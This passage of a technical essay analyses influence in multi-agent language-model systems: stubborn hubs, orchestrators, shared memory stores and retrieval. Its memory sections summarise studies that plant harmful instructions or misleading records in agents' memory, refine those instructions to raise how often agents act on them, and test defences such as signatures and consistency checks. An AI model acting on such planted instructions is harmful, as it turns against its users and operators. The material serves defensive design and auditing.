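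Llama also differs in how the network affects the threshold. For most of the other models, a fully connected population is harder to tip than one with few fixed links. With Phi-4 and randomly placed committed agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention was 28.8% in the fully connected population, but only 12.8% when every agent had four fixed neighbours. With Llama, it was lower in the fully connected population, at 23.7%, than with four fixed neighbours, at 30.7%.

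The share of interactions can't explain either gap, because randomly placed agents' share of interactions equals their share of the population in both networks. Fixed neighbourhoods must have an effect of their own. A few committed neighbours may first tip a small cluster, which then helps to tip the next. A designer who tests a convention with everyone talking to everyone may overestimate how well it will hold up in the real network, or underestimate it if the model behaves like Llama.

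With two of the word pairs, Llama agents never settled on a convention in fully connected populations of 1,000 or more. With one of those pairs, "young" and "old", they did settle on one in the sparse, even networks, but only if they kept the same neighbours.

These agents knew only which words they and their partners had used. They couldn't recognise a hub, so a hub had extra influence only because it interacted more often. Live agents can see who is speaking and may defer to an agent with a title. This is one reason to also test star networks of live agents, as Abedini and colleagues did with groups of six.

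Liu and colleagues, whose model of limited attention links exposure to influence, tested a stubborn hub with live agents. Each agent held a different clue to a problem, while the hub insisted on a wrong answer and read no one else's messages. The researchers controlled how many other agents' messages each agent saw. A group of 24 agents got 5% of the problems right when they saw little besides the hub's messages, and 77% when they saw nearly everyone's. With eight agents, the figures were 8% and 73%, so tripling the group did not weaken the hub's influence when agents mainly read its messages. The hub could reach every agent in all four cases, but the results changed with its share of what they read.

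### Putting stronger agents at the centre

Hubs can also help a group, which Liu and colleagues measured on AgentsNet, a set of coordination problems for agents in a network. Each agent must choose a colour that none of its neighbours has, and can communicate only with those neighbours. The score is the number of conflicts, which are links between agents of the same colour. The team gave each group two stronger agents, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and used a 1.5-billion-parameter version for the rest. They placed the stronger pair at either the nodes with the most links or those with the fewest.

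On networks with pronounced hubs, placing the stronger agents at the centre rather than the edge led to 1.5 fewer conflicts in groups of 8 and 10.6 fewer in groups of 50. In groups of 16, conflicts averaged 9.3 with the central placement and 15.1 with the peripheral one. Moving even one stronger agent from the edge to the centre reduced conflicts from 23.3 to 17.2 in groups of 32.

Liu and colleagues say that the advantage grows with the size of the group, which is true in absolute numbers but not as a share of the links that can go wrong. A network of this type has about 12 links with 8 agents and 96 with 50, so the advantage is roughly 12% of the links in the small group and 11% in the large one. That is still impressive for the large group, where the two stronger agents make up 4% of the members instead of 25%.

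A likely explanation is that the hub has the hardest job, because it has to avoid the colours of many neighbours and a bad choice can cause a conflict on each of its links. The stronger agents were not anchors, since they could change colour after reading their neighbours. The result therefore supports putting the most capable agent at the hub, but provides little evidence on whether that agent should refuse to revise its view.

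The advantage seems to depend on real hubs. In small-world networks, where most agents had about four links, placing the stronger agent at the centre led to 2.2 fewer conflicts with 16 agents but 2.9 more with 32. Liu and colleagues didn't record the results of the separate runs for this comparison, so the reversal may be noise. They also tried both placements in a team of coding agents scored on separate milestones. The central placement did better in one run, and the edge placement did better by almost as much in another, so there is no evidence yet that the stronger agent belongs at the hub when work divides into independent pieces.

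## Judging an orchestrator as an anchor

In a team with an orchestrator, the designer picks the hub when assigning roles. Whether that hub should also be an anchor is an open question. An orchestrator that never revises its view can hold all its workers to a rule, but if captured, it can lead them all away from that rule.

### One agent between all the others

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a centralized team as one whose only links run between the orchestrator and the workers, so the team's influence network is a star. If worker 1 finds a mistake in worker 2's results, worker 2 hears about it only if the orchestrator passes it on.

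The orchestrator therefore acts as a filter, because it decides what each worker learns of the others' findings. It is also a speaker, because it puts its own view into every task it hands out and into the final answer. A good filter changes its view when workers bring good evidence, which an anchor never does. One agent can still be both, because it can hold a fixed view on one question and stay open to evidence on another. For example, an orchestrator can hold firm on "ask a person before deleting customer data" and still accept a worker's correction about which records are duplicates.

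The title of orchestrator doesn't guarantee this position. In the support team, the workers also read a memory store, so each worker gives the orchestrator only 0.60 of the weight it places on its sources. A group can also acquire a coordinator without being designed as a star network. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that one coordinator, while active, issued about a tenth of all assignments on a message board that some 1,200 OpenAI agents shared in July 2026.

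### How closely live agents follow the equations

Abedini and colleagues tested stubborn hubs with six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, used here to test whether they could pick the right software tool for a request. Each agent first answered alone, then spent ten more rounds reading its neighbours' messages and giving its reasons, an answer and a probability for every option. Those probabilities served as its views. One agent defended a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout.

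The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to the agents' stated probabilities afterwards; the agents didn't apply it themselves. They measured the fit with R², the fraction of the variation in views that the rule accounts for. Averaged over networks and prompts, R² ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers fitted the rule to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R² was lower, at 0.77 to 0.97.

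That prediction is easier than it sounds, because views in these groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. A forecast of no change after round 7 might have scored well too. The fit is still a good sign for the version of the rule with a starting pull, given how badly the plain averaging rule predicted final positions for Yazici and colleagues. But the fit is for one set of models, prompts and tasks, so a designer who changes any of them has to measure susceptibility again.

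### What a stubborn hub contributes

Suppose one agent in a group of N is completely stubborn and all the others have susceptibility ψ. Let w be the weight that an agent reading several others gives to the stubborn one. Abedini and colleagues derive the stubborn agent's influence share in three positions:

- At the hub of a star: (1 + (N − 1)ψ) / N
- In a complete network, where everyone reads everyone: (1 + (N − 1)ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))) / N
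- At a leaf of a star: (1 + ψw(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (1 − ψ²(1 − w))) / N

The hub formula takes one step to derive. Each worker reads only the hub, so its settled view is ψ times the hub's view plus 1 − ψ times its own starting view. The hub's view therefore has weight ψ in each of the N − 1 workers and weight 1 in the hub itself, and dividing the total by N gives its average weight. The other two formulas have longer denominators because agents that have moved towards the stubborn one then move each other.

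The hub formula has no weight w because a worker in a pure star has no other source to prefer. The hub gets all of the worker's attention through its position, while a stubborn member of a complete network has to win attention from its peers by reputation or argument. Under the same formula, trust weights that favour one source over another can't protect workers in a star, so their only protection is a lower ψ.

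With six agents, ψ = 0.6 and equal attention to every source, w is 1/5. The next table shows the resulting shares alongside the rates at which agents in the experiments went from correct answers to wrong ones.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Influence share | Average weight in the other five agents' views | Measured rate of agents turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
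| Member of a complete network | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The shares include the stubborn agent's own view, which makes up a sixth of the average wherever the agent sits. The hub's advantage is clearer without that view, because a stubborn agent at the hub moves the others about five times as far as one at a leaf does.

In a larger group, the hub's own view makes up less of the average, and the hub's share tends to ψ. With 60 agents it is still 0.61, while the shares of the other two positions drop to 0.04 and 0.03. A stubborn agent away from the hub can keep its influence only if it holds a fixed part of its readers' attention. If w stays at 0.2 as the group grows, the agent's share tends to 0.23 in a complete network and 0.10 at a leaf.

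Attention can't easily make up for a poor position in a small group either. For the group of six, the formulas imply that a stubborn leaf would need 97% of the hub's attention to supply more than half of the group's average view, while a member of a complete network would need 44% of everyone's attention. The hub supplies more than half at any ψ above 0.4.

### Why the close match proves little

The computed shares in the table use ψ = 0.6, which is only an illustrative value, so their agreement with the measured rates to within 0.03 is not confirmation. With ψ = 0.8, the shares would be 0.83, 0.54 and 0.40, and with ψ = 0.4 they would be 0.50, 0.26 and 0.21.

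The columns also measure different things. A share measures how far the average view moves. For the measured rate, Abedini and colleagues took the questions that all ordinary agents got right by the last round when there was no stubborn agent. They then added a stubborn agent and computed the fraction of ordinary agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. An agent whose confidence in the right answer drops from 0.95 to 0.55 does not count toward this rate.

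For identical agents, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose every worker starts out certain of the right answer and has a susceptibility of 0.6. A stubborn hub raises each worker's belief in its wrong answer to 0.6, so they all switch and the rate is 1. When the stubborn agent is in either of the other two positions, no other agent's belief in the wrong answer comes close to 0.5, so the rate is 0. The measured rates fall between 0 and 1, probably because susceptibility and certainty varied between models, prompts and questions.

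The ranking of the positions is much better supported than the size of the effect. The formulas put the hub first and the leaf last for any group of three or more and any ψ and w between 0 and 1. The experiments gave the same order across the model families, but the size of the effect varied widely. With one set of prompts, the rate averaged over the three positions was 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B.

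Adding workers doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments with four to eight agents, rates were generally lower in larger groups, but they fell least when the stubborn agent was at the hub. The formulas predict this. At ψ = 0.6 and equal attention, going from four agents to eight cuts a leaf's share from 0.39 to 0.20, but the hub's only from 0.70 to 0.65.

The stubborn agent in the experiments was always wrong. The equation treats a correct hub the same way, but language models may not. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites experiments by Qu and co-authors in which simulated peers misled a correct agent far more easily than they corrected a wrong one. A designer should therefore not assume that an orchestrator acting as an anchor would pull workers back to a rule as strongly as a captured one would pull them away.

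The user also doesn't receive the average view. An orchestrator that writes the final answer has complete control over the output, whatever its influence share, so a captured one can deliver a wrong answer even if every worker stays right.

### Why hierarchies resist some faults and not others

All this seems to conflict with evidence that hierarchies withstand faulty agents best. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent hands its work to the next.

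But the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a subordinate, never the agent at the top. In one system it was a debater whose arguments went to a judge, and in the other it was a solver whose work went to a critic. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer to the same subtask and can discard a bad one.

They did test faults in agents that distribute work, though in a flat and a linear system. In the flat system, the coding score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. In the linear system, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. These gaps are modest, but both are in the same direction as the results for stubborn hubs.

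The sizes of the losses need some caution, because the paper's conclusion gives larger ones for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for two ways of introducing faults. There were also only two systems of each type, so other features of their design could explain part of the difference. In some cases a planted error improved the result, because it made the other agents recheck the work and find older mistakes too. This happened in both hierarchical systems and reduced their average loss.

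The six-agent star shows how both sets of findings can be true. Again, ψ is 0.6, and each agent gives equal attention to every source.

| Agent at fault | Weight of the fault in the orchestrator's view | Weight in each other worker's view |
|---|---|---|
| One of five workers | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| The only worker | 0.60 | No other workers |
| The orchestrator | 1 | 0.60 |

An orchestrator that averages the answers of five workers dilutes an error from one of them, even if it never checks anything. It does better if it recognises the error and gives it less weight. But its own errors reach every worker undiluted, and there is nobody above the orchestrator to compare answers.

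In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a team with a supervisor, built in the agent framework LangGraph, looked robust or fragile depending only on where an error started. An error that began at the supervisor reached the whole system, while one that began at a worker reached 9.7% of it. Errors also spread much more from the centre than from the edge in a second framework, CrewAI.

The second row of the table helps explain a seemingly contradictory result. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged, delayed or removed messages between agents on 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of the tasks, but hierarchical teams completed only 3.2%. The supervisor in these hierarchies had one worker and one path for evidence, so it had nothing to compare. The flat team had a second path that brought the worker's evidence directly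 to the agent making the decision.

That second path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so the flat team's advantage was partly built into the test. The advantage was also concentrated in faults that hit the message with the finished evidence. When that message never arrived on the web administration tasks, the flat teams succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs and the hierarchical ones in none. The designs performed almost equally when the fault hit the request to the worker or the result that a tool returned.

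A better model wouldn't have made up for the missing path. In matched runs, changing to the flat design fixed between 19% and 27% of the failures, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. Missing content was particularly hard to notice. Of the failures caused by incomplete messages, 76% gave no immediate sign of trouble because the messages still read normally. An orchestrator can't catch an omission if it doesn't know what a complete report should contain.

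Having several workers doesn't help an orchestrator filter out a mistake they all make. In the support team, all four workers read the same store of old cases, so the orchestrator gets four reports that agents may delete first and ask afterwards, and these can look like independent confirmation. To judge how well an orchestrator can filter, an auditor should count separate sources of evidence rather than workers.

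Even a working filter may reduce extra work more than it improves the final result. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose orchestrator checks the workers' output with teams that simply join the outputs together. From the agents' logs, they estimated that coordination failures multiplied the work by a factor of 17.2 without checking and 4.4 with it. The teams' error rates on the tasks themselves were much closer, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

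Those averages combine tasks with very different results. The centralized teams made 57% as many errors as a single agent in financial analysis, where workers could research separate questions, but 66% more errors than a single agent in a crafting game where each step depended on the last. Both figures are calculated from the success rates that Kim and colleagues report.

There is still no agreement on whether authority itself helps. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on language-model teams contradictory. Its experiment keeps roles, prompts, tools and models the same and changes only whether the manager can send work back for revision or just comment on it. This isolates the effect of authority better than comparing whole systems, which usually differ in many other ways.

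### How much an orchestrator should trust itself

An orchestrator filters weakly if it accepts whatever most workers report, and not at all if it ignores them. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best point in between. A hub and six workers judged whether 448 claims that Snopes had fact-checked were true. All seven agents used the same model, and each gave an answer and its confidence in that answer.

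A formula then produced the hub's final answer. It multiplied the hub's own answer by a self-weight between 0 and 1, and each worker's answer by 1 minus the self-weight. It also weighted every answer by the agent's confidence in it. The second and third columns of the table follow from this formula when all agents are equally confident.

| Self-weight | Hub's part of the total weight | Workers needed to overrule the hub | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Llama 3.3 |
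|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Hub has no vote | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 4 of 6 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 14% | 4 of 6 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 5 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 100% | Workers have no vote | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The best self-weight was 0.75, which gives a hub with six workers a third of the total weight, not three quarters. The hub then keeps its answer when a normal majority of the workers disagree, but changes it when nearly all of them do.

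Han and colleagues write that accuracy rises steadily with self-weight, but in their results it falls when self-weight reaches 1. The drop is only 0.02 to 0.05 and could be noise, since they report only that the standard errors stayed below 0.09. However, it occurred with all three models, in both the star and a three-layer hierarchy. The Llama workers' own accuracy also rose from 0.62 to 0.80 as the hub's self-weight increased, even though they answered before the hub and never read its output. Something other than self-weight must have varied between these runs, so the results are weak evidence for the exact optimum.

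A self-weight of 1 didn't make the hub stubborn either, because the hub had already read the workers' reports when it formed its own answer. The formula only removed the workers' separate votes. Hubs with this weight were right on 75% to 78% of the claims, compared with 64% to 70% for the same models working alone. An auditor who finds that an orchestrator's settings give workers no vote still has to check whether the orchestrator reads their reports.

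For questions of fact, then, the results favour a hub that is hard to persuade but not an anchor. They don't count against an anchor for a rule the designer has already settled, since the workers have no evidence that could show the rule is wrong. But applying a rule often involves facts. An orchestrator that never abandons its rule of asking before it deletes customer data should still listen when a worker reports that what the orchestrator thought was a test file contains customer data.

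The model at the centre also matters. With self-weight at 0.75, Han and colleagues gave half the workers GPT-4o and the other half GPT-3.5. A GPT-4o hub was right on 82% of the claims, while a GPT-3.5 hub was right on 77%, no better than its GPT-4o workers did on average. Strong workers can't help much if the hub doesn't recognise which answers are good.

In every combination, the hub agreed more often with the workers that shared its model. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 workers' answers and 69% of the GPT-4o workers' answers, even though the GPT-4o workers were more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that the hub is more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. Another explanation is that two copies of a model make the same mistakes. Either way, an orchestrator is likely to be a poor check on workers that share its model.

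An auditor can test an orchestrator without running the whole team. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* uses subordin material written in advance and examines what the senior agent does with it. For the support team, one set of reports could contain a single wrong finding among several correct ones, and another could have every worker urge the orchestrator to skip the rule about deletion. The orchestrator should drop the wrong finding and keep the rule. One that keeps the rule but repeats the wrong finding may be a good anchor, but someone else needs to check the facts.

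## Judging a shared memory store as an anchor

A shared memory store carries views from one task into the next, whereas an orchestrator's influence on its workers usually ends with the task. In the support team, the store also shifted the group's views more than the handbook did.

When an agent finishes a task, it writes a record, which the store keeps as it is or condenses into a summary, a fact or a rule. Another agent retrieves it for a later task, acts on it and writes its own conclusion back to the store. The new record looks like a separate observation, but its content may come entirely from the old one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe one form of this as "error reproduction", in which a wrong rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent's log preserves those actions, and a later summary of the log produces the same wrong rule again.

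The danger of a shared memory store depends on how many agents read it and how many can write to it. A store with many readers and one careful writer is a hub that the designer can check. A store with many writers and one reader may often be wrong, but its errors directly affect only that reader. When a store has many readers and many writers, even the least reliable writer can reach as many agents as a hub does.

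Text from people and web pages can also enter the store if an agent saves it. Anthropic's documentation warns about this and recommends read-only access for shared reference material, but its stores are writable by default. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers often neglect to give agents separate areas of a shared store because a common area is more convenient.

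### Corrections last, and so do errors

GitHub (2026) describes a store shared by the agents of Copilot, its coding assistant. If the agent that reviews code notices how a project names its log files, the agent that writes code can follow the same convention in a new service. An agent that finds a record contradicting the current code is told to save a corrected version, so later agents get the correction. In a controlled comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with this memory and 83% without it. This shows that the store is useful, probably in part because agents share conventions, but GitHub did not test whether the store stops agents from drifting away from a rule.

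Errors last in the same way. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. An agent that saves the procedure without the date may still follow it in July and send a payment to an obsolete account.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) measured how such errors spread when a model has only a compressed memory of its earlier work. The model kept a running total of purchases, and its memory was condensed after each one. A single wrong subtotal at the start made about seven of the next eight totals wrong, and a correction at the end rarely helped. Without the planted error, the model made no mistakes, so repeated condensing alone did not cause the errors. They persisted because the model no longer had the original purchases to check against.

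Keeping the sources greatly reduces the harm from a distorted record. In *MemDoctor* (2026), such a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer.

### One record against one peer

Suppose each of 20 agents splits 0.4 of its weight evenly among five retrieved records and the other 0.6 evenly among its 19 peers. A record that every agent always retrieves has a weight of 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, while a peer has 0.6 / 19, or about 0.032, so the record counts as much as about two and a half peers. If agents retrieve it in only 40% of tasks, its average weight falls to about that of one peer.

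Further rounds raise both figures but leave their ratio the same. If the records never change, one peer is stubborn and the other 19 agents are fully open to influence, those agents settle at

x = (0.4r + 0.032s) / 0.432

where r is the average view of the records and s is the stubborn peer's view. Each record supplies 0.185 of the settled view, and the stubborn peer supplies 0.073.

Now suppose that none of the 20 agents is stubborn, and that four of the five records back a rule, with a view of 1, while the fifth opposes it, with a view of 0. The agents all settle at 0.8. If they then replace the four supporting records with summaries of their own view, those records drop to 0.8 and the agents settle at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each further rewrite lowers the agents' view by another fifth, and after ten rewrites it is 0.09. The fifth record is the only one left unchanged, so it acts as the only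 stubborn agent and eventually brings everyone to its view.

If the four good records are read-only and the agents can rewrite only the wrong one, the result is the opposite. The agents go from 0.8 to 0.96 after one rewrite and to 0.99 after two. Four of the five records were right at the start in both cases, so the difference comes from which records the agents can change.

Agents with a built-in leaning towards the rule drift away from it less. With a susceptibility of 0.8 and a starting view of 1, their views settle at 0.88 before any rewriting and never fall below about 0.76.

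### Stores that end up nearly all right or nearly all wrong

Many stores add records without replacing old ones, and a record often states a claim outright instead of expressing partial support. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a store of this kind that a single model both read and wrote. The share of false records tends to grow whenever the chance that the next record is false exceeds the current share. That chance rises with the number of false records the model has just retrieved, so the store tends to move towards one extreme or the other.

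Of 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, only 3.6% ended with between about 31% and 51% of the records false. If the final shares had been evenly spread, 20.6% of runs would have ended in that range. Even with stronger frontier models, 85% of runs ended with the store captured, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Verified records helped more when they came early. Without any, 47% of runs were captured. Adding the same number of verified records at different times lowered that to 20%, 33% or 40%. A designer should therefore fill a new store with verified records before opening it to agents. The exact rates won't apply to most real stores, because these agents retrieved records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to the question instead, the capture rate changed by 50 percentage points.

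### How far a bad record travels

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked bad records through five memory systems. They gave an agent a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat, and placed a harmful instruction once, in material the agent read during the first task. Every later task began with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect those tasks only through memory. The later tasks are therefore a fair stand-in for other agents reading the same store, although the benchmark runs one agent at a time.

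The instruction counts as stored if a memory record contains at least part of its meaning after the first task, and as retrieved if a later task receives such a record. *Task reach* is the share of later tasks in which the agent carries out the instruction, and *run reach* is the share of runs in which this happens at least once. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna in the 93 runs that stayed within one kind of work.

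| System | What it stores | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Task reach | Acted on when retrieved | Run reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 23% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 24% | 39% |
| Letta | Layered memory with a permanent core | 99% | 65% | 15% | 24% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 14% | 15% |
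| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 23% | 25% |

Task reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which agents act on what they retrieve. The second rate is almost the same in four of the systems, so most of the difference between them comes from retrieval. A-MEM searches whole notes, and Memora follows links from facts back to the original episodes, so both often return the instruction. Graphiti stores the instruction almost every time, but its searches return relations between entities, which can leave it out. Mem0 loses the instruction before the search, probably because a model extracts facts from each session and drops the rest.

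Letta's task reach is close to its run reach, which suggests that the agent acted on the instruction repeatedly in a few runs. Letta supplies its core memory with every task, so the agent always reads an instruction that gets into the core. In longer runs that mixed all four kinds of work, task reach fell over time in the other four systems but stayed at about 15% in Letta.

These rates also depend on the instruction. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with versions of the instruction that another model had refined for each system, and task reach rose to between 9% and 46%. In Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%.

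A well-filled store gave some protection, because good records compete with the bad one for retrieval. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the refined versions had a task reach of at most 5%, and zero in Letta. But Memora's run reach was still 45%, so even with a low rate per task, nearly half of the runs can go wrong at some point.

The instruction also spread to new records. With the original version, between 18% and 40% of the retrievals that returned bad content included a record that a later task had written or changed. Those retrievals would probably still have returned bad content if only the first bad records had been deleted. Spread could be worse in a system that saves everything an agent reads, because it would copy old records into new ones, whereas the benchmark leaves retrieved text out of what it writes back.

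### Records that look harmless one by one

A designer might try to keep out bad records by checking each one before the store accepts it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 1,227 cases and ten models. In some cases, a single record is plainly wrong. In others, several records are plausible separately but mislead an agent that retrieves them together, or a record causes harm only in a particular later situation.

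This can also happen by accident. Agents in the support team might record that a folder holds only test files, and later that a customer's archive has moved there. Both records would be true at the time, but a worker that retrieves both might delete the archive without asking.

The table shows how often agents gave the wrong answer that the bad records pointed to. The last column gives their accuracy when there were no bad records.

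| Defence | One plainly wrong record | Records that mislead together | Dormant record | Accuracy without bad records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check when writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| A model judges each new record | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Less reliable sources count less at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

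Checking each record when it is written is worthwhile because the check lowers accuracy by less than one point. But at that stage no one knows which other records an agent will retrieve with it, or for what task. A designer should therefore check again at retrieval, when both are known, and examine the retrieved records as a set. Combining defences cut the overall rate from 63% to 11%, which is still too high for a store that guides irreversible actions.

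A consistency check can also preserve errors. When Chen and colleagues applied one to stores whose records were already mostly false, it favored the false records and left the stores about 99% false with every model. The check is safest in a store that starts with verified records.

### Separate write rights

The most direct remedy is to put settled rules in a store that agents can read but not change, and to keep the agents' own notes in a separate store. Anthropic suggests a similar split, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. Suppose the support team's designer adds a read-only store containing the deletion rule, and each worker shifts half the weight it gives the old cases to this new store. The team's average view then rises from 0.48 to 0.67.

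Read-only access preserves errors too. The support team's old cases stay at 0 because the workers can't change them. If the workers gradually replaced all the old cases with records of their own views, the handbook's influence would reach the store through the orchestrator, and the average would rise to 0.75. A read-only store therefore needs someone responsible for correcting it.

Cryptographic signatures can enforce write rights. In Sharma's *SMSR* (2026), a trusted service signs each legitimate record, and retrieval ignores records without a valid signature. In 15 business scenarios, this reduced the success rate of unsigned bad records from 93–100% to 0%. The scheme doesn't stop a bad record from an authorised writer, because that record also gets a valid signature.

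For those records, Sharma adds a vote. The system finds 20 candidate records, answers the question from five of them drawn at random, repeats this five times and takes the majority verdict. If one candidate is bad, each draw includes it with probability 1/4, so the chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is 10.4%. This is an upper bound on the attack's success rate, which was measured at 8.0%. With only 11 candidates, the bound is 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%, so the vote works well only if the store has enough good records on the subject. The vote also requires five answers instead of one, and adding it to signatures lowered usefulness on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

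### Recorded origin

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a model can't reliably tell where each part of its input came from. The system around the model therefore has to log each record's origin when an agent writes it. A record with a labelled origin can still be false, and Chen and colleagues found that such labels improved outcomes only when they correlated with the truth.

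A record of where each entry came from is most useful after someone finds an error. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 80% of attacks that had passed into learned skills still worked after the original records were deleted. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that when a source was deleted, corrected or outdated, six existing memory systems kept using between 70% and 94% of the affected records.

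Their own method withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. When the records of origin are complete, no affected record stays in use. But the method also loses memory. In tool-use tasks it restored 22–45% of the records that seemed repairable, and in tasks that relied on long-term memory it restored 5–33%. Gaps in the origin records weaken this protection because a repair can't reach a derived record if nobody recorded the link, as *MemTX* (2026) points out. A repair also can't undo an irreversible action, such as a refund that has already settled.

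Deletion does much less damage when each derived record covers less of the conversation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LinEra that deletes every record written while a given source was in view. When each record summarised a whole session, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived records and cut the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8. When each record covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the records and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

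### Expiry and rollback

GitHub deletes Copilot's stored facts after 28 days without use, and may restart that period when an agent validates and uses one. If use alone kept a record alive, the store would mostly delete records that nobody reads and keep a popular error indefinitely, so the validation matters more than the 28-day limit. Copilot's records cite the lines of code that support them, and agents are told to check those lines before relying on a record. When GitHub planted false records with irrelevant or non-existent citations, agents found and corrected them in every test case, but GitHub doesn't report the number of cases. If a rule has a known end date, as in the payment example, the store should keep that date with the record.

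Anthropic keeps a version of every change, so a store can be rolled back to an earlier version. But rolling back to last week's version also discards the good records added since then.

Agents often fail to remove only the bad records from a contaminated memory. Across the 24 setups tested in *MemSecBench*, agents asked to clean one up removed the bad content in 86% of cases, but removed it and kept every required good record in only 56%. The success rate ranged from 21% to 93% between setups, so a designer should test a repair on a copy of the actual store before relying on it.

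A store can also keep fewer things that need repair. Wang and colleagues tested a design that keeps logs of agents' actions and their outcomes, derives rules afresh for each task, and then discards the rules. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents completed 60% of new tasks with this design, compared with 49% when the store kept only derived rules and 54% when it kept only logs and agents derived no rules. The tasks had no planted errors, so the result shows only that discarding the rules needn't reduce performance. A wrong action in the logs can still lead an agent to derive the same wrong rule again.

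## Judging widely retrieved documents as anchors

Agents also read material that none of them wrote, such as help articles, policies and web pages. In the support team, the designer decided that only the orchestrator reads the handbook. When agents search for documents, the wording of each query determines which ones they read. A document can then become a hub without anyone choosing it as one, and a rule meant for every agent can go unread.

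### How a search picks documents

An embedding model turns each document and the query into vectors, lists of several hundred to more than a thousand numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The search ranks the documents by their similarity to the query, usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and passes the k most similar to the language model. Answering with documents found this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

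For a given set of queries, let

Nₖ(x) = the number of queries for which document x is among the top k

Each query retrieves k documents, so the documents' retrieval counts add up to k times the number of queries. If a few documents have counts above the average, the rest must average less.

Hubness is the tendency, in spaces with many dimensions, for a few items to be near very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always 5. With three dimensions the highest counts were about a dozen, and with 100 dimensions they reached several hundred. The usual measure of this lopsidedness is skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical spread of counts:

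S = average of (Nₖ − μ)³ / σ³

Here μ is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. For normally distributed points, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs form near the centre of the data. The average squared distance from a point to all the others is its squared distance from the centre plus a constant, so a central point is closer to the others, on average, than most points are. This hardly matters with few dimensions, because each point has some neighbours much nearer than the rest, but with many dimensions the distances become almost equal, and a small advantage puts the central point on many nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data this advantage eventually grows with the number of dimensions. Real collections form clusters, and their hubs tend to sit near the cluster centres. In six text collections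 represented by word counts, the skewness ranged from 1.2 to 8.8.

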